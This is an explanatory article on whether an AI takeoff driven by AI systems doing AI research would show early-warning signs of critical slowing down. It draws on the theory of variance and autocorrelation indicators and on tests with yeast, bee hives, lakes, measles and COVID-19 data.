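# Whether AI takeoff would be preceded by critical slowing down

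## Takeoff, bifurcation and critical slowing down

Some systems take longer to recover from small disturbances as they approach a sudden change, a pattern called critical slowing down. Slower recovery increases both the variance of a system's fluctuations (their average squared distance from the mean) and their autocorrelation (the correlation of a series with its own values a fixed interval earlier). Ecologists and climate scientists compute both from long records and use them as early-warning indicators, meant to detect the slowing before the change happens.

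An AI takeoff is the period in which AI progress speeds up because AI systems do a growing part of AI research. The question here is whether fluctuations in the data would show beforehand that AI research is about to accelerate on its own. Such a warning would be useful because the acceleration might be hard to see by other means. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting work, describes a "rapid takeoff" view, in which years of progress happen in months or weeks inside AI laboratories, before much deployment. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "takeoff" to mean the clock time from human-level to superintelligent AI. The two periods can begin at different times, since research may accelerate before any system reaches human level.

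The idea of a research loop goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, he reasoned that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (reprinted in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, 2025). Forethought, a research organisation, expects the loop to start in software, with AI systems improving the algorithms and data used to train better AI systems, which would then find further improvements. Each cycle would take about three months, mostly to train a new leading model. Slower loops would run through chip design and the building of chip factories.

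Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because improvements may get harder to find or the loop may run short of something that AI cannot supply. They set out to explain self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with outside inputs (such as human researchers and purchased compute) held fixed. This requires a loop strength, k, above 1, where k is how much further improvement one improvement causes through the loop, net of rising difficulty. Their rough calibration puts k below 1 today, but rising. AI systems already do a good deal of the work. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI counted 3.1 workdays of agent running time per human workday in its research organisation. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) cite this figure in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, but caution that it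 measures operations, not the effective amount of research labour or the returns to it.

### Recovery rates and fluctuations

If the rate of change of a quantity x depends only on its present value, then dx/dt = f(x). A steady state is a value x* at which f(x*) = 0, so x stays there. If a small disturbance moves x to x* + y, the deviation y changes at a rate close to f′(x*)·y, where f′ is the slope of f. If f′(x*) is positive, the deviation grows and the steady state is unstable. If it is negative, say −m, the deviation shrinks as exp(−mt) and the state is stable. The number m is called the recovery rate, and its inverse, 1/m, is the correlation time, or how long a deviation typically lasts.

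A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of a system's steady states as some condition, such as fishing pressure on a fish stock or the temperature of a region, varies slowly. At many bifurcations, the slope at the stable state passes through zero. The recovery rate therefore falls towards zero as the system approaches the bifurcation, a decline called critical slowing down.

Christian Wissel's *Lassen sich ökologische Instabilitäten Vorhersagen?* (1981; roughly, "Can ecological instabilities be predicted?") showed that the characteristic return time in ecological models lengthens towards a threshold, and proposed locating the threshold by extrapolation. His better-known 1984 paper presented the lengthening as a universal law. In 2009 Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, cited the 1984 paper for the proof that slowing down occurs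 in any continuous model approaching a fold, the bifurcation at which a stable state vanishes. Their review gathered evidence from lakes, past climates, fisheries, brains and markets, and is the usual starting point for the field.

Measuring m directly means disturbing the system and timing its return, which is impractical for a climate or an economy. Natural disturbances can stand in. Suppose small independent shocks of amplitude s arrive continually:

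dy = −m·y dt + s dW,

where dW is a random increment with mean zero and variance dt. Over each short interval the shocks add s² dt to the variance of y, and recovery removes 2m dt times the variance. The two balance when

variance = s²/(2m).

A fraction exp(−md) of any deviation is left after a time d, so

autocorrelation at lag d = exp(−md).

Scheffer and colleagues give the same result for shocks that arrive at intervals of length Δt. If the shocks have variance σ², the state's variance is σ²/(1 − α²), where α = exp(−mΔt). With σ² = s²Δt, this approaches s²/(2m) as Δt shrinks to zero.

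If m falls from 1 to 0.1 while s stays the same, the variance rises tenfold, from 0.5s² to 5s². The autocorrelation at lag 1 rises from exp(−1) ≈ 0.37 to exp(−0.1) ≈ 0.90, and the correlation time rises from 1 to 10. All of this can happen without any change in the average level of x, which is why the indicators attract people who want to forecast a jump that the trend doesn't show.

The variance depends on the shocks as well as on the recovery rate. Scheffer and colleagues simulated a harvested population far from its threshold and again close to it. The standard deviation rose from 0.016 to 0.091, and the correlation between successive states rose from 0.76 to 0.90. By the formulas above, that change in correlation implies that the recovery rate fell by a factor of 2.6 and the variance rose by the same factor. The variance actually rose about 32-fold, so something besides the recovery rate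 must have contributed, even in a simulation. When s is constant, the autocorrelation is the cleaner measure of slowing because it doesn't depend on s.

### The fold and the transcritical bifurcation

Two simple equations cover most of the bifurcations in the early-warning literature. The standard form of the fold is

dx/dt = μ − x².

For positive μ, the equation dx/dt = μ − x² has a stable steady state at √μ and an unstable one at −√μ. As μ falls towards zero, the two approach each other, meet and vanish. When μ is negative, there is no steady state and x decreases without limit; in a fuller model it would settle in some other state far away. The slope of μ − x² is −2x, which equals −2√μ at the stable state, so the recovery rate is 2√μ.

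In a transcritical bifurcation two steady states meet and exchange stability. The standard form is

dx/dt = μx − x²,

with steady states at 0 and at μ. While μ is negative, zero is stable. Once μ is positive, zero is unstable and the state at μ is stable. An infection that becomes able to spread makes this kind of change, with x as the number of cases. The slope is μ − 2x, so the recovery rate is |μ| on either side of the crossing.

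| Equation | μ | Recovery rate m | Correlation time 1/m | Variance, in units of s² | Autocorrelation at lag 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Fold | 0.1 | 0.63 | 1.6 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Fold | 0.01 | 0.2 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.82 |
| Transcritical | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Transcritical | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Transcritical | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 | 50 | 0.99 |

A hundredfold fall in μ lowers the fold's recovery rate tenfold and the transcritical rate a hundredfold. Because of the square root, recovery near a fold weakens gradually for most of the approach and steeply at the end. At μ = 0.25, the rate is still half its original value. The variances in the table hold only if fluctuations are much smaller than the gap between the stable and unstable states. At μ = 0.01 that gap is 0.2 for the fold and 0.01 for the transcritical form, so the transcritical variance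 of 50s² is valid only if s is well below about 0.001.

Critical slowing down does not distinguish a violent change from a mild one. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) points out that a population passing a transcritical bifurcation shrinks smoothly to zero, and that an observer would probably notice the decline. The indicators of slowing down still rise. The review cites an experiment in which John Drake and Blaine Griffen cut the food supply of *Daphnia*, a water flea, until the population could no longer replace itself. Variation and autocorrelation increased before the population collapsed.

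### What the indicators need

The derivation requires that the system has a stable state to return to, that the conditions shaping this state change slowly compared with how fast the system recovers, and that small shocks keep arriving.

Critical slowing down requires a stable steady state, but a system without one can still change suddenly. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model food chain of three species, spread over six patches of habitat, whose populations fluctuate chaotically and never settle. A small increase in environmental randomness drives the top predator extinct. Neither the variance nor the skewness of any species' numbers changes beforehand.

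The closer the system is to the fold, the slower the drift must be for the formulas to apply. If μ in the fold equation falls by 0.001 per unit of time, the steady state √μ falls too, and x lags behind it by about 0.001/(4μ). At μ = 0.25 the lag is 0.001, which is negligible beside a steady value of 0.5. At μ = 0.004 the lag is about 0.06, as large as the steady value itself, and the formulas no longer apply. With faster drift, they fail at a larger μ. Faster drift can also tip a system that would have survived the same change at a slower pace. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a simple model of global temperature in which the system keeps up with its moving steady state when the rate parameter is 0.16 but fails to keep up when it is 0.18. No bifurcation occurs in either run, and indicators that assume a system close to equilibrium do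 not apply to the tipping at 0.18.

A shock large enough to throw the system into another state can do so without warning, because the recovery rate was not falling beforehand. A change in the size of the small shocks can also be mistaken for a change in the recovery rate. If the shock size s doubles, the variance quadruples even though the recovery rate m stays the same. The indicators also depend on shocks pushing the system in the direction in which its recovery has slowed. Boettiger and colleagues report a predator-prey model in which the indicators rose when noise was applied to the juvenile prey, and even then only in the juvenile numbers. The same noise applied to juveniles, adults and predators together produced no signal.

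A record of fixed length also becomes less informative as the threshold nears, because successive observations become more correlated. At an autocorrelation of 0.90, a hundred observations estimate the variance about as precisely as ten independent ones would. Chance and confounding trends can also cause false alarms, as Scheffer and colleagues note, and in a grazing model that Boettiger and colleagues discuss, variance and autocorrelation rise and then fall without any bifurcation. Some prominent examples are also disputed. In 2009, Scheffer and colleagues cited rising variance in brain recordings minutes before an epileptic seizure, but *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (2019) challenged that example.

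### A threshold crossed while growing

At first sight, AI research fits the requirement of a stable state poorly. AI capability was rising long before AI systems did any of the research, because companies kept adding researchers and chips. This suggests a rival picture of takeoff, in which loop strength gradually rises past 1 while capability is already growing, and growth that would have faded without more outside inputs begins to feed on itself. A value above which growth feeds on itself is a growth threshold, whether or not the system loses a stable state there. Cunningham and colleagues describe AI research in these terms. With outside inputs fixed, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency falls over time if the system is below their threshold, stays constant if it is at the threshold and rises if it is above. No steady level of efficiency disappears when the system crosses the threshold.

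If this picture is right, the fold and the transcritical form may be the wrong models, and flat indicators would not be reassuring. But the claim needs testing, because a quantity without a steady level can still have a steady growth rate, or a path to which it returns after a disturbance. Whether the return slows near the threshold depends on the equations and has to be derived for each model.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that applies variance or autocorrelation indicators to AI capability data. The nearest work is on detecting acceleration in the trend. In the model of Li and colleagues, capability stays constant for a random time and then jumps by some percentage, and the average wait shortens as capability rises. They ask how many improvements an observer must see to tell a rising arrival rate from a constant one. For small steps the answer is about (12z²)^(1/3)·ℓ^(−2/3),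 where ℓ is the increase in the logarithm of the arrival rate per improvement and z is the normal quantile for the allowed error rate. With their illustrative growth exponent of 0.39, improvements of 10% each and a 5% error rate, the formula gives about 29 improvements, after which capability has grown roughly sixteenfold. This is a best case, since the observer knows the baseline rate and the size of the increment and sees every improvement arrive. Every shock in the model is a permanent gain, so there is no recovery time to measure.

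*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tests whether a sudden acceleration in capability can be detected in simulated benchmark scores. Increasing the noise eightfold made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Noise only hinders this kind of method, whereas an early-warning indicator is calculated from the noise.

*Entropy Collapse* (2025), a preprint on generative models that lose diversity when developers train them on their own output, does discuss critical slowing down. It argues that autocorrelation time and variance stay finite up to the point of collapse and so give no warning. However, the preprint is about degradation rather than takeoff. It also describes the early-warning framework as one for continuous transitions, although the central case in the early-warning literature is the abrupt jump at a fold.

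## Yeast populations pushed to collapse

The best demonstration of critical slowing down before a collapse comes from budding yeast, the species used in baking. In *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) grew it on sucrose, which yeast breaks down outside its cells. Much of the digested sugar drifts to neighbouring cells, so each cell in a sparse population gets little sugar from others and grows slowly. At intermediate densities, growth per cell was about 40% faster, and at high densities competition slowed it again.

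Each day the team moved a small fraction of every population into fresh medium. At a dilution factor of 750, they transferred one part in 750, so a population had to grow 750-fold in a day to maintain its density. Populations that started below a critical density couldn't grow that fast and died out, while denser ones settled at a stable density. These two densities are the unstable and stable states of a fold bifurcation, and they moved closer together as the dilution factor increased.

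Dai and colleagues measured both states at eight dilution factors, which let them map the fold directly. At a factor of 250, populations always survived. Between 500 and 1,600, survival depended on the starting density, and above that range populations always collapsed. In a later yeast experiment, reported in *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* (2018), populations survived at 1,400 and went extinct at 1,600, and a fitted model put the threshold at about 1,505.

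To look for slowing, Dai and colleagues held each group of populations at a fixed dilution factor instead of raising it over time. They let each group settle, then followed at least 46 replicates for five days. The standard deviation of density more than doubled towards the fold, with most of the increase coming after a factor of about 1,000. Above 1,200, the autocorrelation time, an estimate of the correlation time 1/m, rose from less than two days to more than a week. Populations also took longer to return to their stable density.

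These numbers fit the theory fairly well. The correlation time rose from two days to seven, which means the recovery rate m fell by a factor of 3.5. If the shocks stay the same size, the variance s²/(2m) rises by the same factor and the standard deviation rises by a factor of about 1.9. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) rose more than fourfold, but partly because the mean fell. Skewness, another proposed indicator, did not change systematically.

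### What the laboratory supplied

Jeff Gore, whose laboratory ran the experiment, told MIT News that this kind of test is possible in a laboratory but not in the wild. A large part of the reason is that a laboratory can grow many replicate populations. Near the fold, five days is less than one correlation time, so the team would have learned almost nothing about the variance by following a single population for five days. With 46 populations, they could estimate it from 46 independent values on the same day.

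By design, the groups also differed only in their dilution factor, so a difference in fluctuations had an obvious cause. The team also knew from its own measurements that a fold existed and roughly where it was. In their review, Boettiger and colleagues point out that other successful tests had similar advantages. In one, Stephen Carpenter's group added predatory fish to a lake and used a neighbouring lake as a control, after years of research had suggested how the food web could flip. Boettiger and colleagues treat evidence of a fold as a precondition for using slowing as a warning.

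AI research offers none of these advantages. It has only one history and no control for comparison, and it is not known whether the equations that describe it contain a fold.

### False alarms in single records

With only one record, researchers usually calculate variance in a window that moves along the record and check whether the variance rises. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured how often this method goes wrong. They used three records: a simulated population under growing environmental stress; one of the *Daphnia* populations from Drake and Griffen's experiment, kept in a tank called a chemostat; and an Antarctic ice-core record of the approach to a glaciation.

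They fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a fold, and generated 500 artificial records from each model. For each artificial record, they calculated Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the variance always rises, 0 if it has no trend and −1 if it always falls. A τ above a chosen threshold counts as an alarm. A lower threshold detects more real transitions but gives more false alarms.

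They also tested a likelihood method, which measures how much more probable the data are under the model approaching a fold than under the stable one.

| Record | Observations | False alarms when 90% of transitions are caught: variance | Same: likelihood | Transitions caught when 5% of stable records give alarms: variance | Same: likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 40 | 49% | 55% | 25% | 61% |
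| Chemostat | 16 | 81% | 35% | 5.0% | 34% |
| Glaciation | 121 | 93% | 0% | 5.4% | 100% |

Rising variance was close to useless for the chemostat and the glaciation. An alarm that sounds for 93% of stable records and 90% of those approaching a transition does not help distinguish them. The test was a best case, because Boettiger and Hastings had picked this *Daphnia* population for its rising variance before the crash, and the artificial transitions all came from a model with a fold.

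Even the 49% false-alarm rate would be a problem if transitions are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 records are approaching a transition. An alarm set to catch 90% of them would sound for 9 of the 10 and for about 44 of the 90 stable records, so only 17% of alarms would be correct.

The likelihood method did much better on the glaciation record, so the record held information that the variance trend missed. But the method's perfect score shows only that the two fitted models produce clearly different records, not that the glaciation began at a fold. The method also works only if someone first specifies the right pair of models.

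### The prosecutor's fallacy

Researchers often test indicators on historical records chosen because they end in a sudden change. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, argue that this choice biases the test. The prosecutor's fallacy gets its name from cases such as *People v. Collins*, in which an expert witness told a Californian court that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching a description of the culprit. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968. A low chance that an innocent person matches doesn't mean that a matching person is probably guilty, because several people in a city of millions might match.

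To see whether early-warning research makes a similar mistake, Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations that die out below a critical size. They kept every condition constant, so no population was approaching a bifurcation, but 266 populations still collapsed by chance. Boettiger and Hastings then calculated the trends in variance and autocorrelation before each collapse. Rising trends were more common in these stretches of data than in a random sample of the same simulations.

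To cross the threshold, a population has to move far from its stable size. Because it is steadily pulled back, it usually crosses in a quick run of steps in one direction. Successive population sizes in that run are similar and far from the mean, so they raise both the autocorrelation and the variance at the end of the record, even though the recovery rate hasn't changed.

These cases shouldn't count as successes, even though the populations did collapse. Most populations that stray this far return, so a forecaster who saw the same pattern in progress would usually be wrong to predict a collapse. Cutting off the final excursion would remove the bias, but nobody knows where it begins in real data, and the cut could also remove the true signal if conditions really were worsening. The likelihood method didn't detect a false trend in any of the 266 cases, although the authors don't claim it is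 immune. Replicated experiments such as the yeast study avoid the problem because the researchers analyse every population, whether or not it collapses.

The same caution applies to using past technological revolutions as evidence about takeoff. Studying only revolutions that happened can show how often an indicator rose beforehand, but not how often it rose without a revolution following.

### Honey bee colonies

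A study of honey bees did include cases without a collapse. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) used temperatures recorded inside ten hives in northern Italy every 20 minutes from August to November 2018. Beekeepers treated five of the hives against *Varroa destructor*, a parasitic mite, and left the other five, in an apiary 4 km away, untreated. Four of the untreated colonies collapsed, and the other six colonies survived.

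Bees keep a healthy hive near 35 °C in summer, so temperature is a plausible sign of a colony's condition. Proverbio and colleagues removed the seasonal trend and recalculated each indicator as new data arrived, without using later data. They then scored how well each indicator's trend separated colonies that collapsed from those that survived, with 1 meaning perfect separation and 0.5 no better than guessing.

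With daily averages, variance scored 0.32 and autocorrelation 0.48. With the full 20-minute data, they scored 0.53 and 0.38. Both often rose before a collapse, but they also rose in healthy colonies. Average temperature did slightly better, at 0.57 and 0.66. But an alarm set at the average temperature that best separated the two groups in the 20-minute data eventually sounded for all ten hives. With daily averages, the alarm missed two of the colonies that collapsed and sounded for all five treated ones.

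In the three colony models that Proverbio and colleagues analysed, recovery does slow as a rising death rate among foraging bees pushes the colony towards a transcritical bifurcation. But when they simulated the simplest model, a year of data at each of ten death rates showed no lasting significant trend, however often they sampled. They needed about 1,600 days at each rate to find one. Detection is even harder in real hives, because temperature sometimes held steady while the number of bees fell, and its fluctuations were strongly correlated from the start, which can hide a rise in correlation caused by slowing.

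Ten hives are too few to rank the indicators reliably, and mites and collapse coincided so closely that the study can't separate their effects on temperature. The result still matters because the forecasts weren't useful even though the models predicted slowing and the indicators often rose. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) reached a similarly discouraging conclusion about lakes in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*.

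### Sudden changes without slowing

Better data wouldn't help where the theory predicts no slowing. Boettiger and colleagues describe several kinds of sudden change that don't require a bifurcation.

One is a large shock from outside, which Dai and colleagues produced in their yeast by adding salt for a day. Populations at low dilution factors recovered, but those at higher factors went extinct. The highest factor in this test was 825, well below the level of about 1,000 at which the fluctuations began to grow. A population could therefore be vulnerable to a large shock before the usual indicators had risen.

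In a noise-induced transition, conditions stay fixed and a chance run of ordinary shocks carries the system past its unstable state. Take the fold equation dx/dt = μ − x² with μ fixed at 0.25, which gives a recovery rate of 1. If s is the size of the shocks, a standard approximation for the average wait before a crossing is

(π/√μ) · exp(8μ^(3/2)/(3s²)).

Raising s from 0.2 to 0.25 shortens the wait from about 26,000 units of time to about 1,300, so the transition becomes twenty times more likely per unit of time while the recovery rate stays at 1. The abrupt climate changes of the last ice age may be a real example. Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen examined 25 of them in ice-core data, found no evidence of slowing, and concluded that random fluctuations had caused them. Boettiger and colleagues note that a later analysis contradicts theirs.

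In a rate-induced transition, such as the one in the temperature model of Fang and colleagues, the stable state moves too fast for the system to follow. Suppose that the steady states of the fold equation move upwards at speed c:

dx/dt = μ − (x − ct)².

If y = x − ct is the position relative to this movement, then dy/dt = μ − c − y². As long as c is below μ, the system can follow at a constant distance. If c exceeds μ, it falls further and further behind. Indicators of slowing generally fail in such cases, but in this equation they may work if c rises slowly towards μ. The rate of return to the moving path is 2√(μ − c), so deviations from the path then take longer to fade. If c jumps past μ, there is no time for this slowing to appear.

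Faster change also made forecasting harder in a laboratory test. *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* (2016) reports an experiment on *Didinium*, a single-celled predator whose prey supply fell at three speeds. The best indicators, which included body size, scored about 0.7 under slow decline and 0.6 under fast decline. The score is the share of true alarms minus the share of false ones. For AI, the fast case is more worrying because a rapid takeoff would leave little time for a trend in the fluctuations to emerge.

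### Slowing without a sudden change

The opposite mismatch is also common. It occurs in the transcritical bifurcation and the grazing model described earlier, and at some bifurcations where a steady state gives way to regular cycles. Boettiger and colleagues explain that when these cycles start small and grow gradually, an observer might not be able to tell the two sides of the threshold apart, because a steady state disturbed by random shocks looks much like a tiny cycle disturbed by them.

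Rising variance and autocorrelation in AI data would therefore be weak evidence of an approaching takeoff, unless a model of the research loop gave a reason to expect critical slowing down in that loop.

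## An infection whose reproduction number passes one

An epidemic is a familiar example of a system with a growth threshold at one. Its reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one infected person infects in a population where nobody is immune. If R0 is below 1, every chain of infection eventually dies out, but if it is above 1, a chain can keep growing, much as AI progress could sustain itself at a loop strength above 1. People who talk of AI "going critical" mean this kind of threshold, although they usually borrow the term from nuclear fission.

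Southall, Brett and colleagues (2021), in *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions*, show that a simple model of an infection that leaves no immunity reduces to the transcritical form dx/dt = μx − x², with μ = 1 − 1/R0. Recovery from disturbances should therefore slow as R0 approaches 1. But below the threshold the stable state is zero cases, and a population without cases has no fluctuations to measure, so the slowing can be detected there only if infections keep arriving from outside.

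### Cases arriving from outside

*Anticipating the emergence of infectious diseases* (Brett, Drake and Rohani, 2017) models an infection in which new cases arrive from an outside source, such as an animal population, at a constant rate z. Each infected person infects others at rate β and recovers at rate γ, so R0 = β/γ. The model assumes that there are always plenty of people left to infect. *Disentangling reporting and disease transmission* (O'Dea and Drake, 2019) describes this kind of model as suitable for infections that arrive from time to time without spreading far enough to change the population's immunity.

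Per unit of time, arrivals add z to the average number infected, n, while transmission adds βn and recoveries remove γn. Since β = R0·γ,

dn/dt = z − γ(1 − R0)n.

When R0 is below 1, n settles where the two terms balance:

n* = (z/γ)/(1 − R0).

A deviation from n* shrinks at the rate γ(1 − R0). This is the recovery rate m of the earlier sections, a property of the whole outbreak, whereas γ is the rate at which individual patients get better. The correlation time is its inverse:

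1/m = 1/(γ(1 − R0)).

Recovery slows as R0 approaches one because chains of infection get longer and take more time to die out. An imported case leads to a chain of 1/(1 − R0) cases on average, including the imported case, which is two cases at R0 = 0.5 and a hundred at R0 = 0.99.

The variance follows from the earlier formula s²/(2m). At the steady state, γn* people become infected and γn* recover per unit of time, and each event changes the count by one, so s² = 2γn*. Dividing by 2γ(1 − R0) gives

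variance = n*/(1 − R0) = (z/γ)/(1 − R0)²,

which is also the formula that Southall and colleagues report. For a seven-day infection with one imported case a week, the formulas give these values:

| R0 | Average number infected | Standard deviation | Standard deviation ÷ average | Correlation time | Autocorrelation at one week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 days | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 14 days | 0.61 |
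| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 70 days | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 700 days | 0.99 |

Slower recovery accounts for only one of the two factors of 1/(1 − R0) in the variance. The other comes from larger shocks, because more infected people mean more infections and recoveries each day.

The standard deviation and the average both grow in proportion to 1/(1 − R0), so their ratio, the coefficient of variation, stays at 1/√(z/γ) however close R0 is to one. In the yeast experiment, the coefficient of variation rose more than fourfold, partly because the average was falling. When the average rises as a threshold approaches, expressing fluctuations as a percentage of the average can remove the signal altogether.

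The average number of cases is itself an indicator in this model, and if the import rate is known, the variance adds little information. If twice as many cases arrive from outside while R0 stays the same, the average and the variance both double, which could look like an approaching threshold, but the correlation time doesn't change. Brett and colleagues make a similar point about better reporting, which increases the number of recorded cases but should not increase their autocorrelation, so a rise in both is stronger evidence of an approaching threshold. However, according to Southall and colleagues, O'Dea and Drake found that the autocorrelation of case reports does depend on the share of cases reported. This is probably because randomness in which cases get reported adds noise that is uncorrelated over time.

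The choice of quantity to track also matters. O'Dea, Park and Drake (2018), in *Estimating the distance to an epidemic threshold*, found that for many vaccine-preventable diseases the autocorrelation of the number infected almost always indicates the distance to the threshold, while the autocorrelation of the number still susceptible does not. Most health agencies count new cases, and Southall and colleagues explain that these counts are less autocorrelated than the number of people currently infected.

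### How slowly R0 has to rise

The formulas treat R0 as fixed. To see what happens when it rises, Brett and colleagues simulated an infection lasting seven days in a population of 1,000, with one case a week arriving from outside, and raised R0 steadily from 0 to 2 over 10, 20, 30 or 40 years. In the three slower runs, every indicator except the coefficient of variation and one measure of complexity gave a useful signal before R0 reached 1. In the ten-year run, a chance drop in cases just before the threshold disrupted most of the indicators.

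Even that run took five years, or about 260 infection lengths, to reach R0 = 1. Faster change causes two problems. The number infected lags behind the level that matches the current R0, and the window used to calculate an indicator mixes data from different values of R0. In the ten-year run, R0 rose by 0.38 within one 100-week window. By comparison, 260 of the three-month research cycles Forethought describes would take 65 years.

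Brett and colleagues also adapted the likelihood method of Boettiger and Hastings to this model. The method worked better when R0 rose faster, because the data expected under a rising R0 then differ more from the data expected under a constant one. When R0 took 20 years or less to go from 0 to 2 and the window covered at least 200 weeks, the method detected emergence before R0 reached 1 in more than three quarters of runs. But it uses a specific model of transmission, and nobody has an equally well-tested model of AI research.

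Population size also limits the slowing down, since each infection leaves fewer people to infect. By a rough calculation for the same population of 1,000, the correlation time does not grow without limit but peaks at about 16 weeks near R0 = 1, where about 32 people are infected on average. In Brett and colleagues' simulations, the indicators were also weaker in smaller populations.

### Low case numbers above the threshold

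An outbreak may begin some time after R0 passes 1, because growth is very slow at first. With a seven-day infection and R0 at 1.1, the average number infected takes about 49 days to double. Chance adds a further delay when few people are infected, because a new case may recover before infecting anyone.

Dibble, O'Dea and colleagues (2016), in *Waiting time to infectious disease emergence*, worked out how long this delay lasts. If infections last for random, exponentially distributed times, a single imported case starts a major outbreak with probability 1 − 1/R0, which is only 9% at R0 = 1.1. Suppose R0 passes 1 at time zero and then rises by b per year, while z cases arrive each year. The chance per year that a major outbreak starts is then

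z·bt/(1 + bt).

With b = 0.1 and one imported case a month, this gives a median wait of 1.1 years, by which time R0 is 1.11. With one imported case a year, the median wait is 4.2 years and R0 has reached 1.42. Dibble and colleagues' simulations generally produced longer delays than their formula, largely because the simulations used a strict definition of a major outbreak.

After R0 passes 1 but before a large outbreak starts, cases still appear in small clusters much like those seen below the threshold, so low case numbers don't prove that R0 is below 1. A longer wait leads to a larger outbreak because R0 keeps rising in the meantime. If falling vaccination caused the outbreak, restoring coverage to its level in the month before may not be enough to bring R0 back below 1. Dibble and colleagues suggest that frequent imported cases may set off minor outbreaks large enough to trigger a warning.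 Where imported cases are rare, there may be little to observe until the large outbreak starts.

Noise can also make case numbers shift before R0 reaches 1. Olajide, Lutscher and Smith? (2026), in *Early-warning signals for infectious diseases with a social-media compartment*, looked for the point at which average case numbers shifted in simulated epidemics. When randomness came from individual infections, recoveries, births and deaths, the shift came before R0 reached 1 in about 70% of runs. Among the runs where the shift came after the threshold, variance rose before the shift in 69% and before the threshold in 48%. The simulations reached the threshold after only 14.5 days, less than the average length of a reported infection in the model, so they were poorly suited to showing critical slowing down.

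Chance adds much to the delay only while there are few cases. If AI research consists of many improvements under way at once, as it probably does, slow growth would account for most of any delay after loop strength passed 1. An observer could still mistake that slow growth for a sign that the threshold was far off.

### Measles in Niger and other tests

Tredennick, O'Dea and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipating infectious disease re-emergence and elimination*, tested indicators on a measles model fitted to weekly case reports from four cities in Niger between 1995 and 2005. They used the model to simulate what happens after a large outbreak. At first, so few people are still susceptible that each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Births gradually add susceptible people until measles can spread again.

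For each city, they ran 500 simulations at each of six starting levels of susceptibility. They divided the period before the threshold into an early and a late half, and scored each indicator by how often it was higher in the late half, with 0.5 meaning no better than chance. Variance, autocorrelation and the average number of cases were among the five indicators that did well, often with scores near 1. The coefficient of variation did poorly, as the theory predicts. The indicators performed worse when more people were susceptible at the start, because the threshold then came sooner.

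These scores are higher than a health agency should expect. Tredennick and colleagues knew when each simulation crossed the threshold and used that to choose the two halves. Both halves came from populations heading for re-emergence, so the test didn't measure false alarms in places where measles wasn't returning. Real outbreaks may also leave too many people susceptible for a long, slow approach to the threshold. In further simulations, the susceptible group fell below half its fitted starting size after every large outbreak in Niamey, but after only 0.9% of those in Agadez.

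Indicators of critical slowing down have had mixed results on records of real infections. Southall and colleagues describe a method that combines several indicators and signalled the return of whooping cough in every US state where it returned, but also gave false alarms in 30–50% of states. In Kericho, Kenya, autocorrelation rose significantly 24 months before a resurgence of malaria and variance six months before, but the researchers didn't test the method on periods without a resurgence. *Multivariate resilience indicators to anticipate vector-borne disease outbreaks* (2025) takes a favourable view of such results, but notes that the large amount of data the indicators require limits their practical use.

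*Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic* (2025) reports less encouraging results from a controlled experiment. Researchers kept populations of the water flea *Daphnia magna* with a parasite, *Ordospora colligata*, warming some until an epidemic became possible and keeping others at a temperature that prevented one. The warning signals were nearly as common in the control populations as in the warmed ones. Sparse sampling may be one reason. In simulations sampled as sparsely as the experiment, variance and autocorrelation scored slightly below 0.5, while average prevalence scored 0.62.

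### Before the second COVID-19 wave

Europe's second COVID-19 wave offered a test with unusually good data. In *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave*, Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2022) studied daily case reports from 27 European countries between March and October 2020. They estimated each country's reproduction number over time, Rt, which reflects immunity and control measures as well as the virus. For each country, they then selected the period from Rt's lowest point after the first wave to its highest point after it passed 1 again. These periods ranged from 14 days in Denmark to 110 in France.

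For each country, Dablander and colleagues calculated ten indicators, mostly in 15-day windows after subtracting a short moving average. They compared each indicator's trend with its trend in 500 artificial series, generated by a stationary model fitted to that country's data. In theory, every indicator except the coefficient of variation should have risen.

Of the 270 trends, 61 fell significantly and 22 rose. Falls outnumbered rises in 18 countries, and the reverse was true in only four (Estonia, Latvia, Romania and the United Kingdom). Germany had six significant falls and one rise. Other window lengths gave a similar pattern.

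The first wave explains this. Once lockdowns pushed Rt below 1, case numbers began to fall slowly towards a low level sustained by imported cases. With an infectious period of ten days and Rt at 0.8, the correlation time is 50 days, and longer if the disease also has an incubation period. In 22 of the 27 countries, the whole period lasted 61 days or less. Rt was rising again before case numbers had settled, so the records began with the tail of the first wave, and the variance fell as that tail shrank.

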